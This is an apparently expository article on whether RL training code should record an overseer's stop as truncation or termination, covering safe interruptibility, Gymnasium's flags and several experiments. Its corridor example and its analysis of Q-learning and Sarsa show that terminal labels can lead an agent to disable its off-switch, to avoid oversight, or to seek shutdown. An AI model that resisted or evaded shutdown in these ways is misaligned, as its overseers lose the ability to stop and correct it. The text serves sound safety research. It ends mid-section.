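# Recording Oversight Interruptions as Truncation or Termination in Reinforcement Learning

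## Interrupted episodes and what training code records about them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. Training usually runs in episodes, each starting from some initial position, and the training code has to record why each episode ended. It can label the ending terminal, meaning that the task itself is over, or truncated, meaning only that data collection stopped while the task could have continued. The choice becomes awkward when the episode ended because a person or an automated monitor stopped the agent.

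Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a conference paper of 2016, give a small example. A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, which pays 0.6, or it can go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and pays 1. It rains as often as it doesn't. So on half of the robot's trips a human has to hurry out, shut it down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and a robot that learns from those averages will stay indoors. (The comparison is job for job. If the walk outside takes an unpaid step of its own and each box brings the robot back in, two steps earn 1 outdoors against 1.2 indoors, and sorting wins even in dry weather. The numbers work better as an illustration than as a worked problem.)

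In Orseau and Armstrong's example, nobody wanted the robot to stay indoors. They assume that the operator set the rewards correctly, and the human intervened because of the rain, not because of any objection to the robot carrying boxes. They argue that the robot treats the interventions as part of its task, when they should count as external to it. This raises the question of what the training code should record when the human intervenes.

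Deleting interrupted episodes biases the data when the interruptions fall on episodes that would have gone badly anyway. Deletion would happen to work for the robot, since the remaining dry trips each have a return of 1, the same as a trip when nobody interferes. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, describes a case where it fails. An agent chooses between action b, worth 1/2, and action a, worth 1/3 (leaving aside a discount factor common to both). Action a sometimes leads to a poor state and sometimes to a good one, and an overseer interrupts every time the agent enters the poor state. Once the programmer deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data. Its estimated worth rises to 2/3, and the agent switches to a, which also makes interruptions more frequent. The interrupted episode therefore has to stay in the record, with some label on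 its last step.

### States, rewards and the value of what comes next

Understanding what the label does requires the standard framework, the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a state s (for the robot, whether it is inside or outside) and picks an action a. One step later it receives a reward r and a successor state s'. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

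The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and in most work later rewards count for less. The discounted return from a given moment is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A robot that sorts boxes for ever, at 0.6 a step, has a return of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, ten times what it earns on any single step. Most of what a state is worth usually lies in the steps after the next one.

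A value function, V(s), gives the expected discounted return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The agent has to estimate this function, and the learned estimate is often called a critic. The code could wait until an episode ends and add up the rewards, but many algorithms update the estimate after a single step. A state's value equals, on average, the next reward r plus the value of the next state s' multiplied by a discount factor γ, so the code can compute a target, r + γV(s'), and move its estimate of V(s) towards it. This is called bootstrapping because the code uses one estimate to correct another. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, does the same with Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Its target is r plus γ times the highest Q-value available in s'.

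Some tasks do come to an end. A game of chess finishes, or a robot falls over. By convention the agent then enters a terminal state in which it earns zero for ever after, so the value after the last step is zero and the second part of the target disappears. That leaves the code with two possible targets for the last step of an episode:

- with a terminal label, the target is r
- with a truncated label, the target is r + γV(s')

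Suppose the robot steps outside and receives a reward of 0. Rain begins, and the human ends the episode there. The critic currently estimates that a robot outside will carry in one box for a reward of 1 and then sort boxes indefinitely, so the estimated value of being outside is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The target for this step is 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76 if it is labeled truncated and 0 if it is labeled terminal. Over many rainy trips, the two labels lead to quite different estimates of the value of going outside, even though the robot's action and reward are the same.

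The state s' in the truncated target must be the one the robot reached, out in the rain, before anyone reset it. This is easy to get wrong in code because the next entry in storage is usually the start of a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a set of fast routines for these calculations, states that the value stored in the next position belongs to the next episode and that the code must supply the continuation value separately.

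### Time limits and partial-episode bootstrapping

The advice to keep bootstrapping after an artificial ending comes from work on time limits. Researchers often reset a simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the agent sees more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those used only to help training. If the task is to do as well as possible within a fixed period, running out of time is a real ending. The agent then needs the remaining time among its inputs, because the same position can be worth much less with three steps left than with three hundred. If the limit is only there for training and the task would otherwise continue, the paper proposes partial-episode bootstrapping. This uses the truncated target above, so the code keeps γV(s') when time runs out and drops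 it only when the environment itself ends the episode.

They show the effect on a small grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other 20. Each move subtracts 1, and a time limit ends every episode after three steps. An agent whose code treats the timeouts as terminal goes to whichever goal is closer. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learns to go toward the 50-point goal from everywhere, even from cells more than three steps away. It can learn this because the value of the far goal passes back from state to state across episodes, which the terminal label would have blocked at every timeout.

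In their best-known result, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together) in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the timeouts, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In a direct comparison with training episodes of 300 steps, PPO with bootstrapping clearly beat ordinary PPO on both Hopper and a two-legged walker. It also did better on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, where training episodes lasted 50 steps and the test lasted 1,000. Other researchers had found that a large replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the code draws its training batches, badly slowed learning on one gridworld. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the slowdown and removed most of it just by bootstrapping at the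 timeouts.

These experiments are eight years old and use simple bodies, and the practice has long since become routine. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of simulated walking tasks affects learning, found significant gains from the same change. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies whose episodes more often reach the time limit, where one would expect the label to matter most.

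Pardo and colleagues write that their approach "is valid for any early termination causes", and their conclusion makes clear that they mean causes other than the environment's own. An overseer's stop would seem to qualify, but all their experiments used time limits, so the evidence supports this case less well than the argument does. A time limit ends the episode at step 200 whatever the agent is doing, whereas an overseer steps in because of what the agent is doing or where it is. The approach also requires the agent's predictions to be reliable, which takes enough exploration of the states in question. With a time limit, randomising the starting positions can let the agent see every state eventually. But if a human always stops a warehouse robot at the same doorway, the code has to rely on an estimate made without the robot ever having gone through it.

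### Gymnasium's two flags

Many programmers encounter the distinction in Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives training environments a common interface. After each action, the environment returns an observation, a reward and information about whether the episode has ended. In OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, that information was a single flag, "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate field recorded when a time limit had ended the episode, but few people looked at it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the library's maintainers, reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly. (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.)

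Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The maintainers turned down designs under which old code would have kept running, since then nobody would have had a reason to fix the mistake. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial, gives the correct line of code, which in the notation above is

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s')

The common error was to put "done" where "terminated" stands, which sets the value after a timeout to zero.

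Gymnasium's reference page and the paper describing the library distinguish termination from truncation differently. The Farama Foundation's reference page, *Env*, defines an episode as "terminated" when the agent reaches a terminal state of the task's own MDP, such as a goal or a pool of lava, and as "truncated" when a condition outside the MDP ends it. That condition is typically a time limit, but it can also be a robot physically going out of bounds. The paper, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), defines termination as any ending that depends on the state, and truncation as "time-based". Its example is a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line on a path that would wreck it a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects the agent's return. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though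 the race continued.

### Labelling an overseer's stop

None of these definitions mentions an overseer's stop, and they suggest different ways to classify one. If a monitor cuts the robot's power whenever the robot stands in the rain, the episode ends for a state-dependent reason, so the stop looks like a termination under Towers and colleagues' wording. Under the reference page's wording, it looks like a truncation, provided that the monitor lies outside the task's MDP. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, which would include the human and the off-switch. But they add that the boundary between agent and environment can sit in different places for different purposes, and that it is fixed by choosing the states, actions and rewards of the task one cares about. So the person who writes the environment has to decide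 whether the robot should learn a task with the human in it or the task as it would be without one.

The truncation and termination flags matter only when an episode ends. A stop ends the episode because the human switches the robot off, and the next episode begins from a fresh starting position. An override leaves the episode running while the overseer or a fixed safe policy temporarily chooses the actions. Orseau and Armstrong analyse overrides and prove that some algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions during learning do not change what the agent eventually learns to do when it is not interrupted.

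Researchers label human stops differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) treat a stop, such as a passenger ending a self-driving car's trip out of discomfort, as a move into a terminal state with zero reward. They treat the human as part of the task because they want the agent to learn from the stops what people dislike. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) also want the agent to learn from an emergency stop, but they label it as truncation, though they grant that a terminal label would seem natural. They chose truncation because a terminal label changes the dynamics of the task and because, when they tried it, the label alone was enough to make the agent avoid interventions. They represent the overseer's disapproval as a reward of −1, and the target for the stopped step is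 −1 + γV(s').

Whether to penalize an interruption is therefore a separate decision from how to label it. In the warehouse, the human doesn't disapprove of what the robot did, so the reward for the interrupted step stays at 0. For the robot to learn the task as it would be in dry weather, the target must still include the value of standing outside.

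## What each label teaches the value function

Suppose action a in state s earns reward r and always leads to state s', where an overseer stops the agent on arrival with probability p. After each attempt, the code moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards that attempt's target. When the targets differ between attempts, the estimate settles at their average, called the fixed point of the update. We can therefore find a label's long-run effect on the agent's values by averaging the targets over stopped and unstopped attempts.

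With a terminal label, a fraction p of the attempts have the target r. The rest have the ordinary target r + γV(s'). The average is

Q(s, a) = p × r + (1 − p) × (r + γV(s')) = r + γ(1 − p)V(s')

With a truncated label, the stopped attempts also have the target r + γV(s'), so

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s')

and p has dropped out. This second equation is the one that holds in the uninterrupted task, meaning the same environment and reward with nobody stopping anything. If it holds for every state and action, all the values match those of the uninterrupted task, and so does the policy that picks the action with the highest value. Nor does it matter if an action can lead to several successor states, some of which the overseer watches more closely than others, because p drops out for each of them separately.

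The two results differ by γpV(s'). A terminal label therefore has the same effect as a truncated label plus a penalty of γpV(s') for taking the action. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, found an equivalent term while training a small racing car with code that recorded crashes as terminal. They call it a hidden collision penalty because it isn't in the reward function. They also point out that its size changes during training. V(s') rises as the agent improves, and the penalty rises with it, so a programmer can't calculate the penalty in advance from the reward function.

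### How the penalty compounds

If the overseer can interrupt at every step, the factor (1 − p) applies at every step. A reward n steps away is then weighted by γⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ instead of γⁿ, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of γ(1 − p). For example, an agent that earns 1 on every step forever, with γ = 0.99, has a return of 100. If the overseer has a 1% chance of stopping it at each step and the stops are labelled terminal, the learned value settles at about 50, half the return without interruptions.

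Pardo and colleagues arrived at the same terminal formula for their two-goal grid, with r = −1 and p = 1/3. They calculated that a third of the moves ran into the time limit, so when the code treated timeouts as terminal, a cell away from the goals had the value 2/3 × (−1 + γV(s')) + 1/3 × (−1). Their discount factor was 0.99. The cell next to the 50-point goal has a value of 49 under either label, because reaching the goal ends the task. The next three cells out along the route to that goal have values of 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 with the terminal label, and 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6 with the truncated one. The steep drop under the terminal label helps explain why the agent went to whichever goal was closer.

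Some roboticists use this effect on purpose. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", trains legged robots to satisfy constraints by multiplying their future rewards by (1 − δ), where δ grows with the size of the violation. The simulation doesn't reset after a violation, so the robot keeps moving and only the learning target shrinks. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) writes out the resulting objective, which multiplies each reward by the product of γ(1 − δ) over all the steps so far. This is the same compounding as above, except that the violating step's own reward shrinks too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a smooth factor, exp(−λ × total violation), and keeps it separate from the flags for real endings and time limits, so the critic still bootstraps when time runs out.

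These methods rely on the loss of future value to teach avoidance. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that the optimal policy will generally still commit some violations where the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from early termination. An agent trained with terminal stops makes the same tradeoff. It will accept a stop when the task reward it gains is greater than the future reward it loses, and if another route loses less reward, it will take that route.

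### A corridor with a button

In this example, a robot starts at one end of a corridor, and γ = 0.9. If it goes straight, it reaches cell C in one step, with no reward. One more step from C gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, so V(C) = 10. Half the time, an overseer stops the robot when it arrives at C. The robot can also take a detour to C that is one step longer and crosses a button that disables the stops.

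With truncated labels, going straight is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The robot goes straight, since the detour only wastes a step. With terminal labels, half of the straight trips have a target of 9 and the other half have a target of 0, so going straight is worth 4.5 on average. The detour is still worth 8.1 because nobody can stop the robot on that route. So the robot learns to press the button.

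The agent tried both routes while exploring, and one had a higher average return. It can learn this difference without representing the button's purpose, and nothing in its table of values represents the overseer or the prospect of being switched off.

Even infrequent stops can make the detour better under the terminal label. Going straight is worth 9(1 − p), which is less than the detour's 8.1 when p exceeds 0.1. In general, a detour of k extra steps is better when p is greater than 1 − γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a more usual setting, a one-step detour is better once the overseer stops more than 1% of arrivals. If the overseer stops half of them, the robot will take up to 68 extra steps to reach the button.

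The analysis so far assumes that V(C) is positive. Suppose instead that the step from C gives a reward of −5 and then ends the task, so V(C) = −5. The penalty γpV(C) is now negative, so it acts as a bonus.

| Value of C | Route | Truncated label | Terminal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | straight | 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | detour over the button | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| −5 | straight | −4.5 | −2.25 |
| −5 | detour over the button | −4.05 | −4.05 |

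With the terminal label, the robot now heads straight for the watched cell, where a stop spares it the loss half the time. If a different button on the detour made the stop certain, that route would be worth 0, the highest value available, and the robot would go out of its way to be switched off. With truncated labels, it also takes the detour, but only because the extra step delays a loss. Any detour of the same length would do as well, whichever button was on it. Orseau and Armstrong want a safely interruptible agent to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

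Negative values are common. Many tasks give the agent a negative reward for each step or for the energy it uses, and an agent that is still bad at such a task will expect negative rewards for a long time. The sign can also depend on a constant added to the rewards. In a task with no natural end, adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ). If stops are labeled as truncations, this doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so it behaves as before. If they are labeled as terminations, the added constant can change the sign of V(s') and turn an agent that avoids stops into one that seeks them. Honda and colleagues subtract the average reward from every step's reward to stabilize the training of their car, which is safe because their method treats no transition as terminal.

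### Terminal stops with the added reward set to zero

Pronovost and colleagues tested the terminal label on its own in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a landing area. They trained an expert policy on the game's real reward, then used it in place of a human supervisor. In their standard set-up, the expert triggered an emergency stop whenever the learner picked an action that was worse than the expert's own by more than a fixed margin. The learner started from a weaker policy, trained to imitate recordings of the expert, and fine-tuned it with a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic from a replay buffer and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

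The learner never receives the game's real reward during fine-tuning. Its objective contains a reward of −1 for each stop and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In this test, the stop reward was set to zero on every step and the stops were labelled terminal. If we ignore the drift penalty, the target for a stopped step is therefore 0, whereas a truncated label would have given γV(s').

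The learner gained nothing by changing its starting policy, so it should have kept it. Instead, it learned to avoid the stops, and its landing success rate fell sharply.

The result agrees with the formula only if the critic's values were positive, but in theory they should have been zero. A policy that hasn't drifted incurs no drift penalty, so the starting policy should be worth exactly 0 in every state, leaving a terminal label nothing to remove. Pronovost and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that a policy can't collect its other rewards once the episode has ended, but they don't say where those rewards came from. The most likely source is the practical algorithm. Its drift penalty combines a reward for actions that the starting policy would probably have taken with a bonus for variety, and the two cancel only if they have equal weight. The settings they list let SAC adjust the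 weight on variety automatically. Any surplus would then accrue on every step until the episode ended, and a terminal label would remove that value. This is an inference, since their plot doesn't show the two terms separately.

The terminal label is the best explanation for the collapse and the rarer stops, though the evidence is a plot from one simulated game with simulated stops. Unstable fine-tuning could also have caused the collapse, but the researchers took steps to prevent it. On another task, Half Cheetah, a policy collapsed with the added reward at zero. They traced this to how they computed the starting policy's probabilities, and fixed the problem in all their experiments. They also froze the policy for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million steps while the critic caught up, and chose that period by checking that performance held steady with zero added reward. Instability also wouldn't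 obviously make the stops rarer.

### What a network learns near a crash

The one-tenth-scale racing car provides a second test, with more measurements. Honda and colleagues had it learn to drive fast on slippery indoor tracks and in simulation. After each crash, a fixed controller backed it away from the wall and the learned policy took over again. A crash differs from an overseer's stop, but it raises the same labelling question, because driving resumes afterwards and a terminal label trains the value function as if it didn't.

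The experiment used the TD-MPC2 algorithm to compare three targets for the crash step. The first treated the crash as terminal. The second, a "timeout" target, bootstrapped from the state after the recovery as though the recovery had taken a single step. The third, which the researchers proposed, used the same later state but discounted its value by the actual duration of the recovery.

The simulated values were close to what the algebra predicts. Far from any crash, the return was about 26. Just before a crash, the return measured by the terminal target dropped almost to zero, while the return that includes the driving afterwards fell by only about a third. One would expect a drop of that size from the delay, since recoveries took 38 steps on average and 0.99³⁸ is 0.68. Honda and colleagues then varied the length of the recovery artificially. With their target, the critic kept 80% of the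 post-crash value when recovery took 30 steps and 31% when it took 640, whereas the critic trained on the terminal target barely changed. Exact discounting gives 74% and almost nothing, so the small networks understated the difference. The terminal label therefore does the most damage when recovery is quick, such as when a supervisor can restart a robot within seconds.

The car's behaviour is harder to explain this way. If a terminal label adds a penalty for crashing, the car trained with it should have crashed less. In simulation, it crashed in 70%, 87% and 73% of evaluation runs on the three courses, against 3%, 30% and 33% with Honda and colleagues' method. They found that the terminal critic couldn't reproduce the sudden drop in value next to the wall and smoothed it out, just where a fast driver needs accurate estimates. The fixed point is the value the updates move toward, but a neural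 network may not reach it. A terminal label on an overseer's stops could likewise fail to teach the agent to avoid them reliably, while still distorting the values it uses for everything else.

The correct target wasn't enough by itself, either. Without the subtraction of the average reward, it scored 47, 131 and 84 on the three courses, compared with 53, 136 and 162 for the terminal label. The large gains came from using the correct target and the subtraction together. Applied to SAC, the full method raised returns on two courses and lowered them on the third. The difference was large on the real track, with an average return of 68 against 4 when driving continued after crashes, but each version had only one training run.

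### When a truncated stop is neutral

The claim that a truncated stop leaves the learned values alone depends on four premises:

- the code records the state that the agent had reached when the step ended
- the stop adds no reward or cost of its own
- the stop doesn't alter that state
- the agent learns the value of that state from occasions when nobody stopped it.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes a case that nearly satisfies all of these premises. At each training step, with a fixed probability, the code sends the agent back to its starting point. It makes no value update across the jump and computes the targets from the underlying transition as if there had been no reset. The paper argues that the optimal policy stays the same for an agent that stores a separate value for each state and action, because resets change neither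 the rewards nor the definition of value. They change only which trajectories the agent sees. Resets also occur at random, regardless of what the agent is doing, so the last premise is much easier to satisfy than with an overseer who watches particular places.

The first premise fails if the code stores the starting position of the next episode in place of s'. In the corridor with V(C) = 10 and p = 0.5, half of the straight trips would have a target of 0.9 × V(start). If the robot always goes straight, V(start) = 4.5 + 0.45 × V(start), which gives 8.18. This is slightly above the 8.1 for the detour, so the robot leaves the button alone, but it presses the button once p exceeds about 0.53. The robot learns as if a stop sent it back to the start to try again, which is a milder punishment than losing all future reward. From a bad position, the same mistake makes being stopped better than continuing.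 For a move into a state with value 2, the correct target would be 1.8, but a stop there would produce a target of about 7.4, giving the robot an incentive to go back and be stopped again.

An overseer may break the second premise deliberately by attaching a penalty to the stop. It can also break by accident. Suppose the step into C should have earned a reward of 3, but the power went off before the code recorded it. At p = 0.5 the straight route then loses 1.5 on average, and a truncated label doesn't restore it. The opposite error is to keep counting rewards after the overseer has taken control. Honda and colleagues set the reward to zero while their recovery controller was driving. Their reward function favors forward speed, so reversing away from a wall would otherwise have counted against a policy that wasn't driving.

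The third premise is the hardest to check, because stopping a machine usually changes its state. If an emergency brake acts before the final sensor reading, the code records a stationary car, and even an accurate critic supplies the value of the wrong state. Similarly, suppose a robot drives into a ditch and someone puts it back on the road before saving the last observation. If the episode is labeled as truncated, the target bootstraps from the value of being on the road, and the robot learns that driving into ditches is harmless.

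Something like this happened with the timeout target in the car experiments. That version did worst of the trained versions, with returns of 11, 84 and 53 on the three courses, and all its evaluation runs ended in a crash. Honda and colleagues attributed this to the car driving too aggressively because recovery carried no penalty beyond the explicit one for crashing. The missing subtraction of the average reward may have contributed, but the version that counted the recovery time also lacked that subtraction and scored higher on all three courses, although the scores varied a great deal between runs. Honda and colleagues wanted the value of driving with the recovery controller available, so their fix was to count the recovery time properly. Someone who wants the value of the task without a rescuer would need to record the car's state when it is up against the wall.

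As for the last premise, the robot learns V(C) = 10 in the corridor from the half of arrivals in which it carries on. If the overseer stopped it on every arrival, V(C) would keep its initial value, so an initial value of 0 would make the truncated target 0, the same as the terminal target. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require the probability of interruption to stay below 1 during learning, though it may approach 1 in the limit.

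### Bootstrapping as compensation

Orseau and Armstrong credit an earlier idea of Armstrong's as the first attempt at the problem: give the agent "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from an interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked out a general version. They consider an agent that pursues one reward, R, until some moment and a different reward, R', from then on. Left to itself, the agent would spend the first period preparing for the second. They prevent this with a single payment just after the switch:

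C = V*(R) − V(R')

The first term is the most the agent could still have expected to earn under the old reward, and the second is what it expects to earn under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this payment acts optimally for R before the switch and for R' after it.

Their example is a robot at a concert venue that hands wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point if a spot check finds a mistake with a wristband and gains a point for each drink it sells. If it adds up both rewards, its best plan is to give everyone a wristband, which earns an expected 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. The reward adjustment between the two jobs cancels whatever the robot stood to gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging people by their apparent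 age.

When an overseer stops the agent and the episode ends, there is no second job, so V(R') is zero and the compensatory reward is just the value of the state the agent had reached. This reward arrives one step after the action, so it is discounted to γV(s'), and the action's target becomes r + γV(s'), which is the truncated target. Bootstrapping at a stop therefore works as an automatic compensatory reward. In the corridor, it gives the robot 10 for being stopped at C, the same as it would have earned by carrying on. The critic supplies this value and revises it during training, so nobody has to calculate it, and it never appears in the recorded rewards.

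Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof uses the true expected reward and an agent that knows how its environment works, while a critic in training has only an estimate. With one-step targets, this is less of a problem than it sounds. If the critic overrates C at 14, the target is 12.6 for both stopped and unstopped trips. This error will bias the robot toward C, but not toward or away from the stop.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility*, last edited in 2017, describes the remedy slightly differently: after an interruption, update the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Read literally, this sets the target for the stopped step to the current estimate of Q(s, a), which leaves the estimate unchanged, just as skipping the step would. Skipping is safe only if the stops are unrelated to the action's outcome. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 10 and a state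 worth 2, and the overseer stops 80% of arrivals at the bad one. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 5.4. Code that skips the stopped steps trains on five good outcomes for every bad one and estimates 7.8, much the same bias as deleting the interrupted episodes. Labeling the stops as truncation avoids this bias because the code still uses the state that the action led to.

This kind of compensation makes the agent indifferent to the stop, but gives it no reason to cooperate. In the corridor, the robot leaves the button alone because pressing it takes an extra step. If the two routes were equally long, both would be worth 9 under truncated labels, and chance would decide whether the robot disabled its off-switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the same problem in agents that are unsure what people want. It finds that giving the agent a reward equal to what it would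 expect on reaching the state with the shutdown button doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid that state. In one example the agent accepts shutdown, but only because avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward. In a less favourable version, nothing the human does can bring the expected reward above zero. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. Bootstrapping can't do that, because the critic estimates only the value of the state the agent reached.

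## Stops that end an episode and overrides that continue it

When someone carries the warehouse robot inside, most training code would end the episode. Orseau and Armstrong instead model the interruption as an override, so the recorded data look as if the agent itself decided to behave differently for a while. Applying their theorems to stops therefore requires one more step of argument.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

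An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy, π_int, picks the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff. The third part, θ, caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent whose own policy is π then takes action a in state s with probability

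θI(s) × π_int(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

Orseau and Armstrong treat I and θ as parts of the agent. They describe how reliably the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. θ stays below 1 during training and rises towards 1 in the limit, so an agent in training ignores the button now and then by design.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures that both start from whatever situation the interrupted training has brought the agent to and contain no further interruptions. In one, the agent follows the policy it has learned, π, and in the other it follows the best possible policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes the difference in value between the two futures vanish. The strong version of the definition requires the difference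 itself to go to zero, and the weak version only its average over time. Neither version requires the agent to earn much reward while the interruptions continue.

The policy that gets the most reward under interruptions generally fails the test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1 again, but with probability θ the overseer forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

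If nobody interferes, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With θ = 0.5, the same policy is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

The middle term is the second step, which now gives a reward of 1 only half the time. The last term ignores later interruptions and assumes full reward from the third step onwards, so 1.75 is an upper bound. Staying in state 1 and always choosing b has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The best policy for an agent that expects interruptions is therefore to stay out of state 2, where the overseer can interrupt it. If the interruptions then stopped for good, this agent's value would remain 0.2 below that of the best policy at every step. The difference never shrinks, so the policy isn't even weakly safe.

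### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An override changes which action the agent takes in s', but Q-learning's target uses the highest Q-value in s' regardless of that action. In the example, Q-learning values the move to state 2 at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and one round of b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, whatever θ is, so it chooses a. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the task is finite, every state can be reached from every other, rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink suitably and the agent explores enough.

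Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action that the agent really takes next:

r + γQ(s', a')

With overrides, a' sometimes comes from the interruption policy, so Sarsa learns the value of its interrupted behavior. In the example, Sarsa's value for moving to state 2 ends up below 1.75, and it settles on b. Sarsa therefore isn't safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

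Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, changes one line of code. It samples a' from the agent's own policy in s' and uses its Q-value in the target, but never executes a'. When the overseer has taken control, the executed action therefore differs from the one in the target. On average, the update is then the same as ordinary Sarsa's in the uninterrupted task, so the Q-values converge to the same values for any θ.

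Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weak version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, one that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down, although the proof concerns an agent with endless time to learn. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be repaired as easily, and how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at two o'clock every night. Operators would want the agent to prepare for these by finishing or securing its work, but an agent that acts as if no interruption were coming has no reason to.

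### The same substitution at a stop

A stop can be written as an override with a single action, "off", after which no reward ever arrives. Q(s', off) is then zero. If the code uses the action that really came next, as Sarsa does, the target for the last step before the stop is

r + γQ(s', off) = r

Under the terminal label, the target at a stop is r alone. If the code instead draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, the average target is r + γV(s'), where V is the value of that policy. This is the target under the truncated label, so bootstrapping at a stop makes the same substitution as Safe Sarsa at the one step where it matters.

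The same reasoning gives the cost of an override to an agent whose targets use the real next action. If the overseer takes over in s' with probability p and chooses action a_int, the value of the step into s' falls by

γp × (V(s') − Q(s', a_int))

For a stop, Q(s', off) = 0, so the formula gives γpV(s'), the hidden penalty of the terminal label. Overrides usually carry a smaller penalty because the agent can still collect reward afterwards. If the agent always picks its highest-valued action, the override penalty is also never negative, since the overseer can only substitute an action the agent could have chosen itself. The penalty for a stop can be negative because "off" isn't one of the agent's available actions. A terminal label can therefore make an agent seek out stops when V(s') < 0.

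The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible therefore does not apply when stops are labeled terminal, because it relies on the term γ max Q(s', a'), which the terminal label deletes. A programmer who chose Q-learning for this property, and then recorded each stop as the end of the task, would have an agent that learns to avoid stops.

Möhn tested stops of this kind in an informal notebook, using cart-pole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole by moving left and right. He ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1.0 units to the right, and compared the cart's average position before the first crossing with that of agents trained without the stops. The average moved from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 under a version of Sarsa. Both agents kept further from the boundary, as one would expect if the stops counted as terminal. But the notebook doesn't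 record how the code labelled the last step, an earlier version of the experiment gave quite different numbers on every run, and Möhn writes that he ended up with more questions than answers. Because every crossing ended the episode, neither algorithm learned about states beyond the boundary, so both would have had little to bootstrap from even if the last step had been labelled as truncated.

### Recording an override

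An override needs no end-of-episode flag, because the episode continues. Unlike with a stop, though, the designer must decide whether the code should store the action the agent proposed for that step or the one that was carried out.

The earlier corridor, with a reward of 10 one step beyond cell C and a detour over the button, shows why the answer matters. Suppose the overseer no longer stops the robot at C but drives it back to the start half the time, which takes one step and gives no reward. Suppose also that the robot can sense whether the button is down.

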